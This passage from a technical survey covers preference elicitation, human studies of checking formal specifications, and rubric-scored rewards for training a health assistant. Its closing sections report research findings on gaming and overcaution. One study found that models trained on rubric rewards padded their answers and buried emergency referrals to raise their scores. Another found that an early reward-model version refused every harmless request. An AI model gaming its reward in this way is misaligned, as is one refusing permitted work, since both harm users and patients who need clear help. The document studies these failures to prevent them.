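| Referral | referral worth 4, tips worth 6 | 2 |
| Tips | referral worth 10, tips worth 1 | 9 |

The regret of an option is the utility lost by choosing it instead of the best one available. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss under any utility function that fits the answers. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Here that is the referral, and the designers would lose at most 2 points by choosing it.

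The calculation also helps choose the next question. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes a common strategy of having the person compare the recommended option with the one that would cause the most regret. If the designers say they prefer the referral to the tips, the referral's maximum regret falls to 0 and the program can stop, even though the referral may still be worth anything from 4 to 10 points.

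However, the rule doesn't account for how likely each value is. If the upper limit for tips were 20, the maximum regret would be 16 for the referral and still 9 for the tips. The program would recommend the tips, even if nobody thought they were worth anywhere near 20. A carelessly chosen limit can therefore affect whether the program tells a patient that they need an ambulance.

The main alternative is Bayesian. The program starts with a probability for each possible utility function, updates these probabilities after every answer, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. This method needs a sensible starting distribution, but it handles mistaken answers better, because a wrong answer makes the person's true utility function less probable, whereas under minimax regret it can rule that function out permanently.

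Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, for both approaches, the best set of options to recommend, if the person will pick one, is also the most informative set to offer as the next question. A team that can show the designers three draft replies therefore doesn't have to choose between good drafts and informative ones. The result covers one question at a time, and they find it robust to the kinds of error they model in people's answers.

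Regret-based questioning had done well with simulated users before Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested it with 40 people in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*. UTPREF helps students find rental housing, using minimax regret to make recommendations from an incomplete GAI model of each user's preferences. The study examined whether the system found users' best or nearly best options, whether users understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether questions that respect the theory behind GAI tables measure preferences more accurately. Students looking for housing are a favourable test because they are choosing for themselves and can judge a listing when they see it. Success with UTPREF would be only indirect evidence that the method works for designers of a health assistant, who answer on behalf of patients they will never meet.

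A program that helps someone find a flat can stop asking questions once it has found one good recommendation, but training a policy requires a score for every reply the policy writes, including poor ones. Stopping that early would leave many of those scores undetermined, and a low maximum regret for the recommendation doesn't limit the errors in ranking the other replies.

### Easy answers and informative ones

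One reason to use qualitative statements is that people are able to make them. Viappiani and Boutilier say it is widely acknowledged that people find it hard to assess their own utilities, especially in precise numbers. Different questioning techniques can also produce quite different numbers for the same person. *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling* (2025) argues that comparisons are often a more robust signal than numerical scores, which are noisy. In interface studies by Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, people who wanted to add detail to a rating preferred giving affective feedback to using a finer scale. They also didn't want to make extra effort when it seemed unnecessary.

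Numbers are useful because they settle tradeoffs that the five rows of the CP-net leave open, such as the one between a referral and tips.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because the questions need not take the same form as the specification. Viappiani and Boutilier represent preferences as numerical utilities but ask people only to choose between options. These choices narrow the range of possible utilities, so nobody has to state a number. This seems the best compromise for a written objective, provided that the specification records both the remaining range and the number the developers finally use. Otherwise a reader can't tell which numbers came from the designers' answers.

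A program can also get more out of each answer by assuming something about the form of a person's preferences. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2015), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, motivate this by people's limited patience for questions. They assume that a person compares options on the most important criterion first. The numbers in one of their examples could describe faults in three draft replies:

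| Draft | Safety faults | Length faults | Tone faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a designer prefers draft A to draft B. B has fewer faults in length and tone, so safety must come first. It follows that A is better than C and C is better than B, so this one answer orders all three drafts. A need not be better than C if criteria can be equally important, with their faults added together. If safety and tone count equally, for example, A and C have one fault each and are tied. Working out what follows from a list of answers takes polynomial time if the criteria have a strict order, but is co-NP-complete if even two can be equally important.

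These methods treat preferences as something people already have. Viappiani and Boutilier note that, according to research in behavioural economics, people often construct their preferences while making a decision. So the designers' early answers may differ from their later ones without either being a mistake. In the studies by Pommeranz and colleagues, people found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected which outcomes were desirable. An interface for writing specifications could support this kind of exploration by showing how the eight replies move when someone changes a weight.

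### Learning a CP-net from choices

A program can try to learn the tables from choices between outcomes, instead of having designers fill them in. The number of choices it needs depends mainly on how many parents each attribute may have.

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, use the VC dimension to measure how hard CP-nets are to learn. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible combination of answers fits some net. They consider only swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in a single attribute. For acyclic nets over n yes/no attributes, the VC dimension is exactly 2ⁿ − 1. If no attribute may have more than k parents, it is at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1.

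The second formula also gives the number of table rows in the largest net the limit allows. For three attributes with at most one parent each, that number is 5, the same as in the assistant's net. Each row is a fact about the person that can't be inferred from the other rows.

By a general theorem, the minimum number of questions needed in the worst case is about 0.415 times the VC dimension. For 20 attributes with no limit on parents, even the best method needs at least about 435,000 questions. If each attribute has at most two parents, the minimum is only 32. The theorem applies to programs that can both ask about single pairs and propose an entire net, receiving a counterexample if the net is wrong. Alanazi and colleagues regard questions about single pairs as easier to use in practice, and give algorithms that ask only those.

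A simple search shows how such questions can reveal a net's structure when each attribute has at most one parent. To find what the preferred length depends on, the program asks:

1. If the reply has a referral and tips, should it be brief or detailed? The designers say brief.
2. If it has neither? They say detailed. The answer has changed, so length depends on referral or tips.
3. If it has a referral but no tips? They say brief, as in the first case. Removing the tips made no difference, so the parent is referral.

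With more attributes, each further question halves the list of possible parents. Learning a net of 20 attributes takes at most seven questions per attribute, or 140 in all.

Choices that people have already made are harder to learn from, because they rarely come as swaps. Two replies to the same message usually differ in referral, length, tone and much else, so checking a choice between them against a CP-net may require a search for improving flips. Alanazi and colleagues report an earlier proof that checking whether a given net agrees with a set of choices is NP-hard, even when the number of parents has a fixed limit and the outcomes differ in at most two attributes. The same work showed that such nets can be learned efficiently from random swaps, but that no efficient method can reliably learn them from arbitrary random comparisons. Writing pairs of replies that differ in one attribute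 would therefore help developers learn a CP-net from annotators, but they would give up the large sets of ordinary comparisons they already have.

Mistaken answers can corrupt the structure as well as the rows. Suppose a designer is asked whether a referral is better than none, first for detailed replies with tips and then for brief replies without them. If the designer is tired and gets the second answer wrong, the program records the preference for a referral as dependent on length or tips and adds a false arrow. In a CP-net, an arrow also makes the parent more important than the child. If the false parent is length, the net has a cycle, because length already depends on referral.

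Repeating questions helps if the errors are random. If each answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, 140 questions produce about 14 errors. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about four, but requires asking 420 questions in total. Repetition doesn't correct the error when the designers consistently misread a question. Alanazi and colleagues consider the harder case in which an adversary chooses which answers to corrupt, and show that under certain assumptions their algorithm for nets with one parent per attribute can handle wrong or missing answers.

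A method by Labernia and colleagues learns one net for a whole group and treats a member's departures from it as noise. That may be reasonable for recommending films. But if one doctor in ten wants a warning that the others consider unnecessary, treating that doctor's answers as noise settles the disagreement without discussion.

### Where the attributes come from

All these methods start from a list of attributes, usually chosen by whoever builds the system. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, point out that people often think in other terms. For example, many car buyers want a safe car, but a parent may mean air bags and child restraints, while someone who drives a high-performance car may mean brakes and roll bars. A catalogue can't simply add "safe" as an attribute, because its meaning depends on the buyer.

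One method lets the user name a feature and learns its definition by asking about examples, such as "Do you consider this car safe?" A car's utility is the value the user places on its catalogue attributes, plus a bonus if it meets the user's definition. These values, the bonus and the definition are unknown, so the program calculates the maximum regret over every combination that fits the answers.

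"Refers the person to emergency care" needs a definition too. One doctor may accept "you might want to get this looked at today", while another may require the reply to name a service and tell the patient to go now. Suppose the program can check eight simpler properties of a reply, and a definition can require, forbid or ignore each of them. There are then 3⁸, or 6,561, possible definitions. One example can eliminate many of them. If a doctor accepts a reply with no phone number, every definition that requires one is wrong.

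Boutilier and colleagues learn the definition and the utilities together because learning about one can make questions about the other unnecessary. If the program has learned that a safe car must have side air bags, and that no car in the user's price range has them, the rest of the definition no longer matters. They add that well-chosen features can greatly reduce the number of questions and make the remaining preferences more independent of one another. The extra attribute "the use of tips suits the length" did this for the weighted goals.

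The method works only for features that the program can define in terms of simpler ones. Boutilier and colleagues exclude aesthetic features, for example, and recommend learning those from large amounts of data. Much of what people value in text, such as reassurance that isn't patronising, probably can't be defined from simpler features either.

The method also cannot find an attribute that nobody has named. If annotators comparing two replies consistently prefer one, even though both have the same value for every listed attribute, the list is missing something. The designers still have to read the replies to work out what it is.

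### Changing how people answer

Learning from comparisons requires assuming a rule for how people make them. A program that assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong preferences, even from careful answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's answers to fit the rule, whereas the usual remedy is to find a more realistic rule.

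The participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. They then compared pairs of short paths. One rule, common in RLHF, says that people prefer the path with the higher total reward. Another says that they prefer the path that departs least from the best possible decisions. (The paper calls the size of this departure "regret", but it has nothing to do with uncertainty about utilities.)

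For example, a vehicle starts eight moves from the goal. Path A takes three moves, collects a coin and ends nine moves from the goal. Path B takes three moves straight towards the goal and ends five moves away. A scores higher along the way, with −2 points against −3. But the vehicle can still earn at most 41 points after A and 45 after B, so B is the better decision, with an overall result of 42 against 39.

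The researchers tried three interventions: showing people each path's score under one of the rules, training them to apply a rule, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for decision quality. They measured the effect by calculating how well each rule predicted people's answers, given the points those people had been taught.

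| Intervention | Intended rule | People, intervention / control | Closer fit to the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown | total reward | 39 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Scores shown | decision quality | 43 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training | total reward | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training | decision quality | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new game | total reward | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 |
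| Training, then a new game | decision quality | 10 / 10 | no |
| New question | total reward | 9 / 9 | yes, p < 0.05 |
| New question | decision quality | 9 / 9 | slightly, not significant |

Showing people the scores is not practical, since developers who already knew the true scores wouldn't need to ask anyone. Training is practical, but the effect of training people on decision quality did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating decision quality and then learning another game tired people out. People's answers were also already close to the decision-quality rule without training, which left less room for improvement. In another experiment, with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, neither new question significantly moved answers towards its intended rule, and one significantly moved them towards the other question's rule.

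The groups are small in every experiment except the first. The significance tests compare individual answers, and each participant in the training experiment gave 50. One person's answers are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

Answers that fit the rule more closely usually led to a better learned reward, but not always. People trained to judge by total reward gave answers in the same game that matched the rule more closely, yet the rewards learned from those answers produced good play less often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. The paper attributes this to a problem in recovering rewards from such answers.

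The difference between these two rules mostly disappears when annotators compare single replies from a language model, as they do in most RLHF, so the results don't show that current reward models are wrong in this way. The results do show that answers depend partly on the question and on the respondent's training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other work in which annotators answered differently when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. They conclude that such judgements are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

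Written objectives have the same problem. A reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula to describe how people choose, and a GAI table filled in by local queries relies on people holding the neighbouring attributes at their reference values. Designers who imagine tips in every reply will answer 0.9 where they should answer 0.7, and the wrong number will look as precise as the rest of the table. Training the designers might prevent this, but it can also make their answers more consistent without making them more accurate, and outside an experiment nobody has the correct scores to check them against.

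A hospital could at least ask about the same tradeoff in two ways. After filling in the tables with local queries, the designers could choose between a few complete replies and check whether the tables' totals agree with their choices. If not, they can trace the conflict to particular entries and ask those questions again.

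## Experiments on whether people can check formal specifications

The main argument for written objectives is that a person can find their faults by reading them. Researchers could test this by giving people specifications with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for CP-nets, GAI tables, goal bases or preference programs.

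A few studies come close to testing whether people can check a formal preference specification. *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, by Allen, Chen and colleagues, notes that researchers usually choose a preference model on the assumption that it describes people accurately, but the paper is concerned with how well models fit people's preferences. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes a system that learns a model from a user's choices, explains it to the user and revises it after feedback, which relies on users noticing the model's errors. The UTPREF study examined whether people understood a recommendation rule, not whether they could find an error in a specification. The best available evidence therefore comes from studies of other formal languages and simple statistical models.

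### Applying a rule to one case

Someone who reads a goal base must at least be able to tell whether a reply satisfies each formula. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) tested this skill with logical formulas written as indented English lists. Each of 25 people answered 60 questions about driving, emergency triage and a hand game. In a driving question, for example, they read the conditions under which a car speeds up and decided whether it would do so in the situation shown. They could not rely on common sense alone, because some of the rules described a bad driver.

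People answered 92.6 percent of the questions correctly and took about 33 seconds for each. Longer formulas took more time but did not significantly reduce accuracy. However, the researchers had already dropped the two longest kinds of formula because people in pilot studies were unwilling to work through them. Negating a whole group of conditions did reduce accuracy, and 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" as particularly hard. The health assistant's goal "D and T agree" contains this kind of negation because it means "both or neither".

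Most people can apply a short rule to a single case. An auditor has the harder job of working out what the rule implies for every case.

### Judging everything a rule allows

In a task closer to an audit, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could tell if a specification guaranteed a win in a game of capture the flag. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each question showed a map and a specification that limited the blue team's movements. A specification might require a player to always stay in the left half of the map and to reach the flag between steps 10 and 20. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning every plan that obeyed it would win, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan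 would satisfy it and still lose.

The 62 participants each answered 30 questions and earned money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would average 50 percent.

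Participants tended to err towards approval. Most of their answers were right when a specification was valid and wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. An auditor who does this will approve specifications that also allow a loss, which an audit is supposed to catch.

Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly correlated with accuracy (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The others were slightly less confident in their wrong answers. An expert's confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that a specification is sound.

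Siu and colleagues also varied the presentation, using logical symbols for some questions, indented English for others and a decision tree for the rest. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it. The length of the specification, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, did not significantly affect accuracy either. The researchers then looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

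In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy by making people search for example plans. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game as either "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw plans before answering. They needed three plans that obeyed the specification and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw plans.

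| Group | People who completed the task seriously | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 20 minutes | 62% |
| Drew plans, no feedback | 15 | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Drew plans, with feedback | 15 | 40 minutes | 67% |

Guessing between two answers gives 50 percent accuracy, so the overall accuracy of 65 percent is less of an improvement over 45 percent than it appears. The groups were small and did not differ significantly. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the effect of drawing plans with feedback between a loss of about 6 points and a gain of about 16. This rules out a dramatic improvement from a single session, but a useful improvement is still possible.

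Accuracy in this study did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid, so the approval bias is less firmly established than the 2023 results alone suggest. However, Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed another team's data on temporal logic, and they cite older experiments that found it with the specification language Z.

Without feedback, 34 percent of the plans people drew broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. People who correctly rejected an invalid specification were less likely to have drawn a plan that obeyed it than those who wrongly approved it. Some of the correct rejections therefore rested on counterexamples that the specification already ruled out. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "trying to get tagged", which amounts to searching for the worst plan the rules allow.

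### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied which mistakes people make in linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the language in the game experiments. Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made an error while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic. The team first collected questions and answers from 90 students, then tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

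| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Many of the mistakes involved "until", which in this logic requires the second event to happen. Suppose a hospital writes "the assistant names no dose until it has asked about allergies". The formula forbids any conversation in which the assistant never asks about allergies, even if it never mentions a medicine. About half of the 2021 students missed this meaning of "until" when reading formulas, and so did two of the researchers.

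The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". A formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first moment. If the hospital writes "if the patient mentions chest pain, refer them" without "always", the formula covers only the patient's first message. A reader with the same misunderstanding will think the formula is correct. A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers have learned the same wrong meaning.

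### When people can see the weights

Temporal logic has no weights, so the closest evidence on specifications that add up points comes from a different kind of study. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same for the apartments used to compare the groups.

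People who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely, and seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting a bad one. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

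A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices, found the same result. The effect disappeared in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In a fourth, a message warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. The message improved their estimates, and among those who received it, seeing the numbers no longer made a significant difference. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted people from the apartment itself. This would also explain why people did worst on ordinary apartments when they saw all eight numbers.

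These participants were estimating prices, not auditing a model, and most had no reason to look for faults. The readable weights seem to have got in their way. The weights did help the researchers, who were looking for a weak point. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the odd apartments to exploit this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say this would have been harder with an opaque model.

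### Paraphrases and examples

Language models can now translate a formula into ordinary English. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret temporal formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model, and used the classroom findings to improve the prompt. But paraphrases may be of limited help. Indented English did not measurably help Siu's participants. Hurley and colleagues deliberately left out English translations because earlier experiments had found that people reading them use everyday reasoning where they need strict logic. A model's paraphrase can also be wrong, and a reader who can't follow the formula has no way to notice.

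Concrete examples have better support. In 2026, Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, presented a tool called PICK that spares people from judging formulas at all:

1. A user describes in English what a rule should do, and a language model writes several candidate rules.
2. Software finds concrete cases that some candidates accept and others reject.
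3. The user accepts or rejects each case. A candidate drops out after two answers that contradict it.
4. The process normally stops when one candidate is left, or none.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with text-matching patterns, access-control policies and temporal logic. For patterns and policies, people were significantly more accurate with it than when they inspected the candidates directly. For temporal logic, it let novices do as well as people with training. The tool eliminates a candidate only after two contradictions because, in early trials that required only one, many participants eliminated every candidate. People find it easier to judge examples than formulas, but they still make mistakes with examples.

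The same idea would work for preferences. Suppose one draft of the assistant's specification gives referral, length and tips the weights 8, 2 and 1, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. The drafts agree on 27 of the 28 pairs of replies. Software could show the designers the remaining pair and ask whether a detailed reply with a referral and no tips is better than a detailed reply with tips and no referral. A doctor could answer that without understanding the weights.

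Other tools generate examples for a single specification. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations with the help of a program that shows what a formula means in concrete cases. The paper reports that the program helped the researchers find and fix gaps between their formulas and their intentions, even though they had a background in logic. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 to write test cases from a requirement stated in English. They found that the tests could detect many of the wrong specifications that people had written.

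### How far the results carry over

There are good reasons to think people would do better with preference languages. Most of the misreadings Greenman's team found concern time, and these languages have no "until" or "always". Siu's participants, most of whom had little formal training, had to combine a specification with a map and an opponent in a game they had just learned. The assistant's designers would know their subject, and could print all eight replies in order and look at them.

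However, preference languages can also be misread. A CP-net's arrows imply unstated priorities, entries in GAI tables can be misleading, and answer set rules can cancel preferences elsewhere in the file. Even Lang, an expert, misidentified the best team in a nine-line example. No one has measured how often these features mislead other readers, but there is no obvious reason they would be easier to spot than a missing "always".

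Familiar attributes may make a specification harder to check. In experiments that Siu and colleagues review, computer scientists trained in the specification language Z reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to things in the real world. Similarly, a doctor reading a line about referrals may assume it says what a sensible hospital would have meant.

None of these experiments compared a written specification with a reward model, which is the comparison needed to choose between them. An accuracy of 45 percent is poor, but nobody can predict a reward model's scores by reading its weights. The results give good reason to reject the claim that a specification is easy to check just because it is short and formal. They don't show that a neural network would be easier to check, and they can't be used to estimate how many faults a hospital's own reviewers would miss in a goal base.

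### Asking queries instead of reading

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that an auditor does not have to read them. The participants in these experiments had to search through the possibilities in their heads, which computers do better. Hurley and colleagues suggest software that automatically shows people the edge cases.

The hospital's check on the GAI tables is an example. A reader would have to compare 16 pairs of replies to confirm by hand that no reply without a referral outranks one with a referral. A program needs only two searches, one for the highest-scoring reply without a referral, which scores 3, and one for the lowest-scoring reply with a referral, which scores 8. The approval bias can't affect this result, because the program looks for the worst case whether or not the auditor expects a problem.

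The gap between the two scores also lets the designers add four minor criteria worth 1 point each without losing the guarantee, but a fifth would allow a tie.

An auditor would want at least these queries:

| Query | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Worst case: what are the lowest score with a referral and the highest without one? | 8 and 3 |
| Counterexample: which reply without a referral beats one with a referral? | None at present. With nine minor criteria worth 1 point each, a reply without a referral can score 12 and beat one with a referral that scores 8. |
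| Effect of an edit: which pairs change order if the weight of the referral is lower? | With a weight of 4 instead of 8, none. With a weight of 2, one pair reverses and two become ties. |

The counterexample is probably the most useful result for a non-logician, because it is a pair of replies that a doctor can compare. The searches can be slow for large specifications with many overlapping goals, but not for one of this size.

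As with the penalties derived from the CP-net, a policy that usually gives the best reply but sometimes omits the referral can have a higher average score than one that always refers the patient briefly but adds unwanted tips. For training, an auditor therefore also needs to query how often the first policy can omit the referral and still have the higher average. If it gives detailed advice with tips and no referral in a fraction q of its replies, its average is 11 − 8q, which is above the second policy's 10 whenever q is less than one eighth. If the designers cut the weight of the referral to 4, the limit rises to one quarter, but an auditor who checks only the ranking would miss this because every pair of replies keeps its order.

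### What queries leave unchecked

A query is itself a formal statement, and someone has to write it. In Greenman's experiments, both researchers and students made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. "No reply without a referral outranks one with a referral" is simple, but a query about exceptions or the course of a conversation may not be. A query also covers only the circumstances its author includes. In the answer set program where a diagnosis on file cancelled the need for a referral, testing only patients without such a diagnosis would not reveal the problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether auditors of preference specifications think of the right queries. The results with PICK are encouraging, but its software chose the cases and people only judged them.

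A query also can't reveal an attribute that the designers left out. For example, a reply that tells a patient with crushing chest pain to go to hospital but to drive there alone gets full credit for the referral under the specification. A search over referral, length and tips won't find the problem, because none of those attributes covers how the patient gets there.

Above all, a query assumes that the replies have been labelled correctly. Suppose a detailed reply with home-care tips mentions in its last paragraph that some people with these symptoms end up in hospital. If the person or neural network labelling the replies counts this as a referral, the reply scores 9 instead of 3. It then outranks a detailed reply without tips that clearly tells the patient to call an ambulance, which scores 8. The program's result is still correct, because every reply labelled as a referral outranks every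 reply that isn't. To find this error, the hospital has to compare the labels with the replies.

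## Training experiments with written criteria judged by a language model

Developers already train language models on objectives that resemble goal bases. Once a language model has judged which of a rubric's criteria a reply meets, a formula turns the verdicts into a reward:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge decides the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the utility of a goal base in which every goal is a single atom. If the health assistant's three goals become criteria with weights 8, 2 and 1, the one-line instruction to call an ambulance scores 11/11, or 1, and a detailed reply with tips but no referral scores 3/11, or 0.27. The second and third criteria express their logic in words, so the judge has to apply it.

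A rubric reward therefore combines a formula that anyone can read with inputs from a neural network. Rubrics also tend to apply to only one prompt each. The medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards* has 20,166 prompts, and a language model wrote about 155,000 criteria for them. A doctor could check one rubric in a few minutes but could not realistically check them all.

### Rules about refusals

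OpenAI tried a version of this in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and to answer harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They broke this policy into yes/no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a reply, and a linear formula combines the estimates:

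total reward = learned score + w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

The learned score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness. Each φ is one of about 20 features. Most are probabilities of single propositions, but some are products of several probabilities, so a reply counts as an "ideal" refusal only if it probably has every required part and no forbidden one. The researchers generated replies of known quality and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them correctly.

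They then compared three models on 353 prompts, without knowing which model had written which reply:

| Safety training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score weights both kinds of error equally. A developer who cared mainly about disallowed content would still choose the model trained on human comparisons.

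The researchers' first version of that model refused every harmless request in the test set. They discovered only after training that too few of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a refusal as the worse reply, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. They had to add refusals to the data and train again. In the rule-based version, a refusal of a harmless request loses points directly.

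The exact weights mattered far less than the choice of judge. In automated tests on a smaller model, hand-chosen, evenly spaced weights gave F1 scores of 92.9 and 93.1, compared with 94.1 for fitted weights, a difference about as large as the statistical error. The largest grader classified 94 percent of propositions correctly, the next largest 75 percent, and the smallest 44 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

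The total reward is still only partly readable, since a high score from the learned reward model can make up for a broken rule. Mu and colleagues also expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as essay writing.

### A rubric for every prompt

*Rubrics as Rewards* removed the learned score and applied the method to medical and science questions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which measures how many standard deviations each reply's score is from the average for its prompt. They used the rubric in two ways. In one, the judge checked each criterion and the formula added up the weights of those the reply met. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

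On HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31 percent higher than a model trained with a judge that had no rubric. Part of the gain came from reference answers, which the rubric writer had seen. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with a plain judge scored 23.9 percent, one trained with a judge that had a reference answer scored 31.7 percent, and one trained with a judge that had a rubric based on the reference answer scored 35.9 percent. The researchers did not compare rubrics with a trained reward model.

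The single rating did best overall, and the researchers concluded that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8.

The formula also contradicts the instructions for writing the rubrics, under which a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7, so meeting two important criteria more than makes up for missing an essential one.

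### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the results of training models on such a sum. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each. They ran 300 steps of GRPO three times for each main setting, and used one judge for training and another for evaluation.

They measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The evaluation judge agreed with physicians on these criteria almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure).

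On Qwen3-4B, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. On Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the smaller model's answers from before training, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs they decided.

The trained model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

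A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all criteria, of the probability of meeting each one times its share of the total weight. If a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water have equal weights, they earn the same reward, but the policy can add the reminder every time and often gets the decision wrong, so it can gain more by adding reminders. Because the criteria are added together, nine minor ones can also outweigh a missing referral.

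The researchers also showed that the problem can be detected before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing the answer. A hospital could run this test on its own rubric with a few hundred calls to the judge.

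### What restores appropriateness

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
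| Sum, with the same penalty, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, with one added criterion about appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

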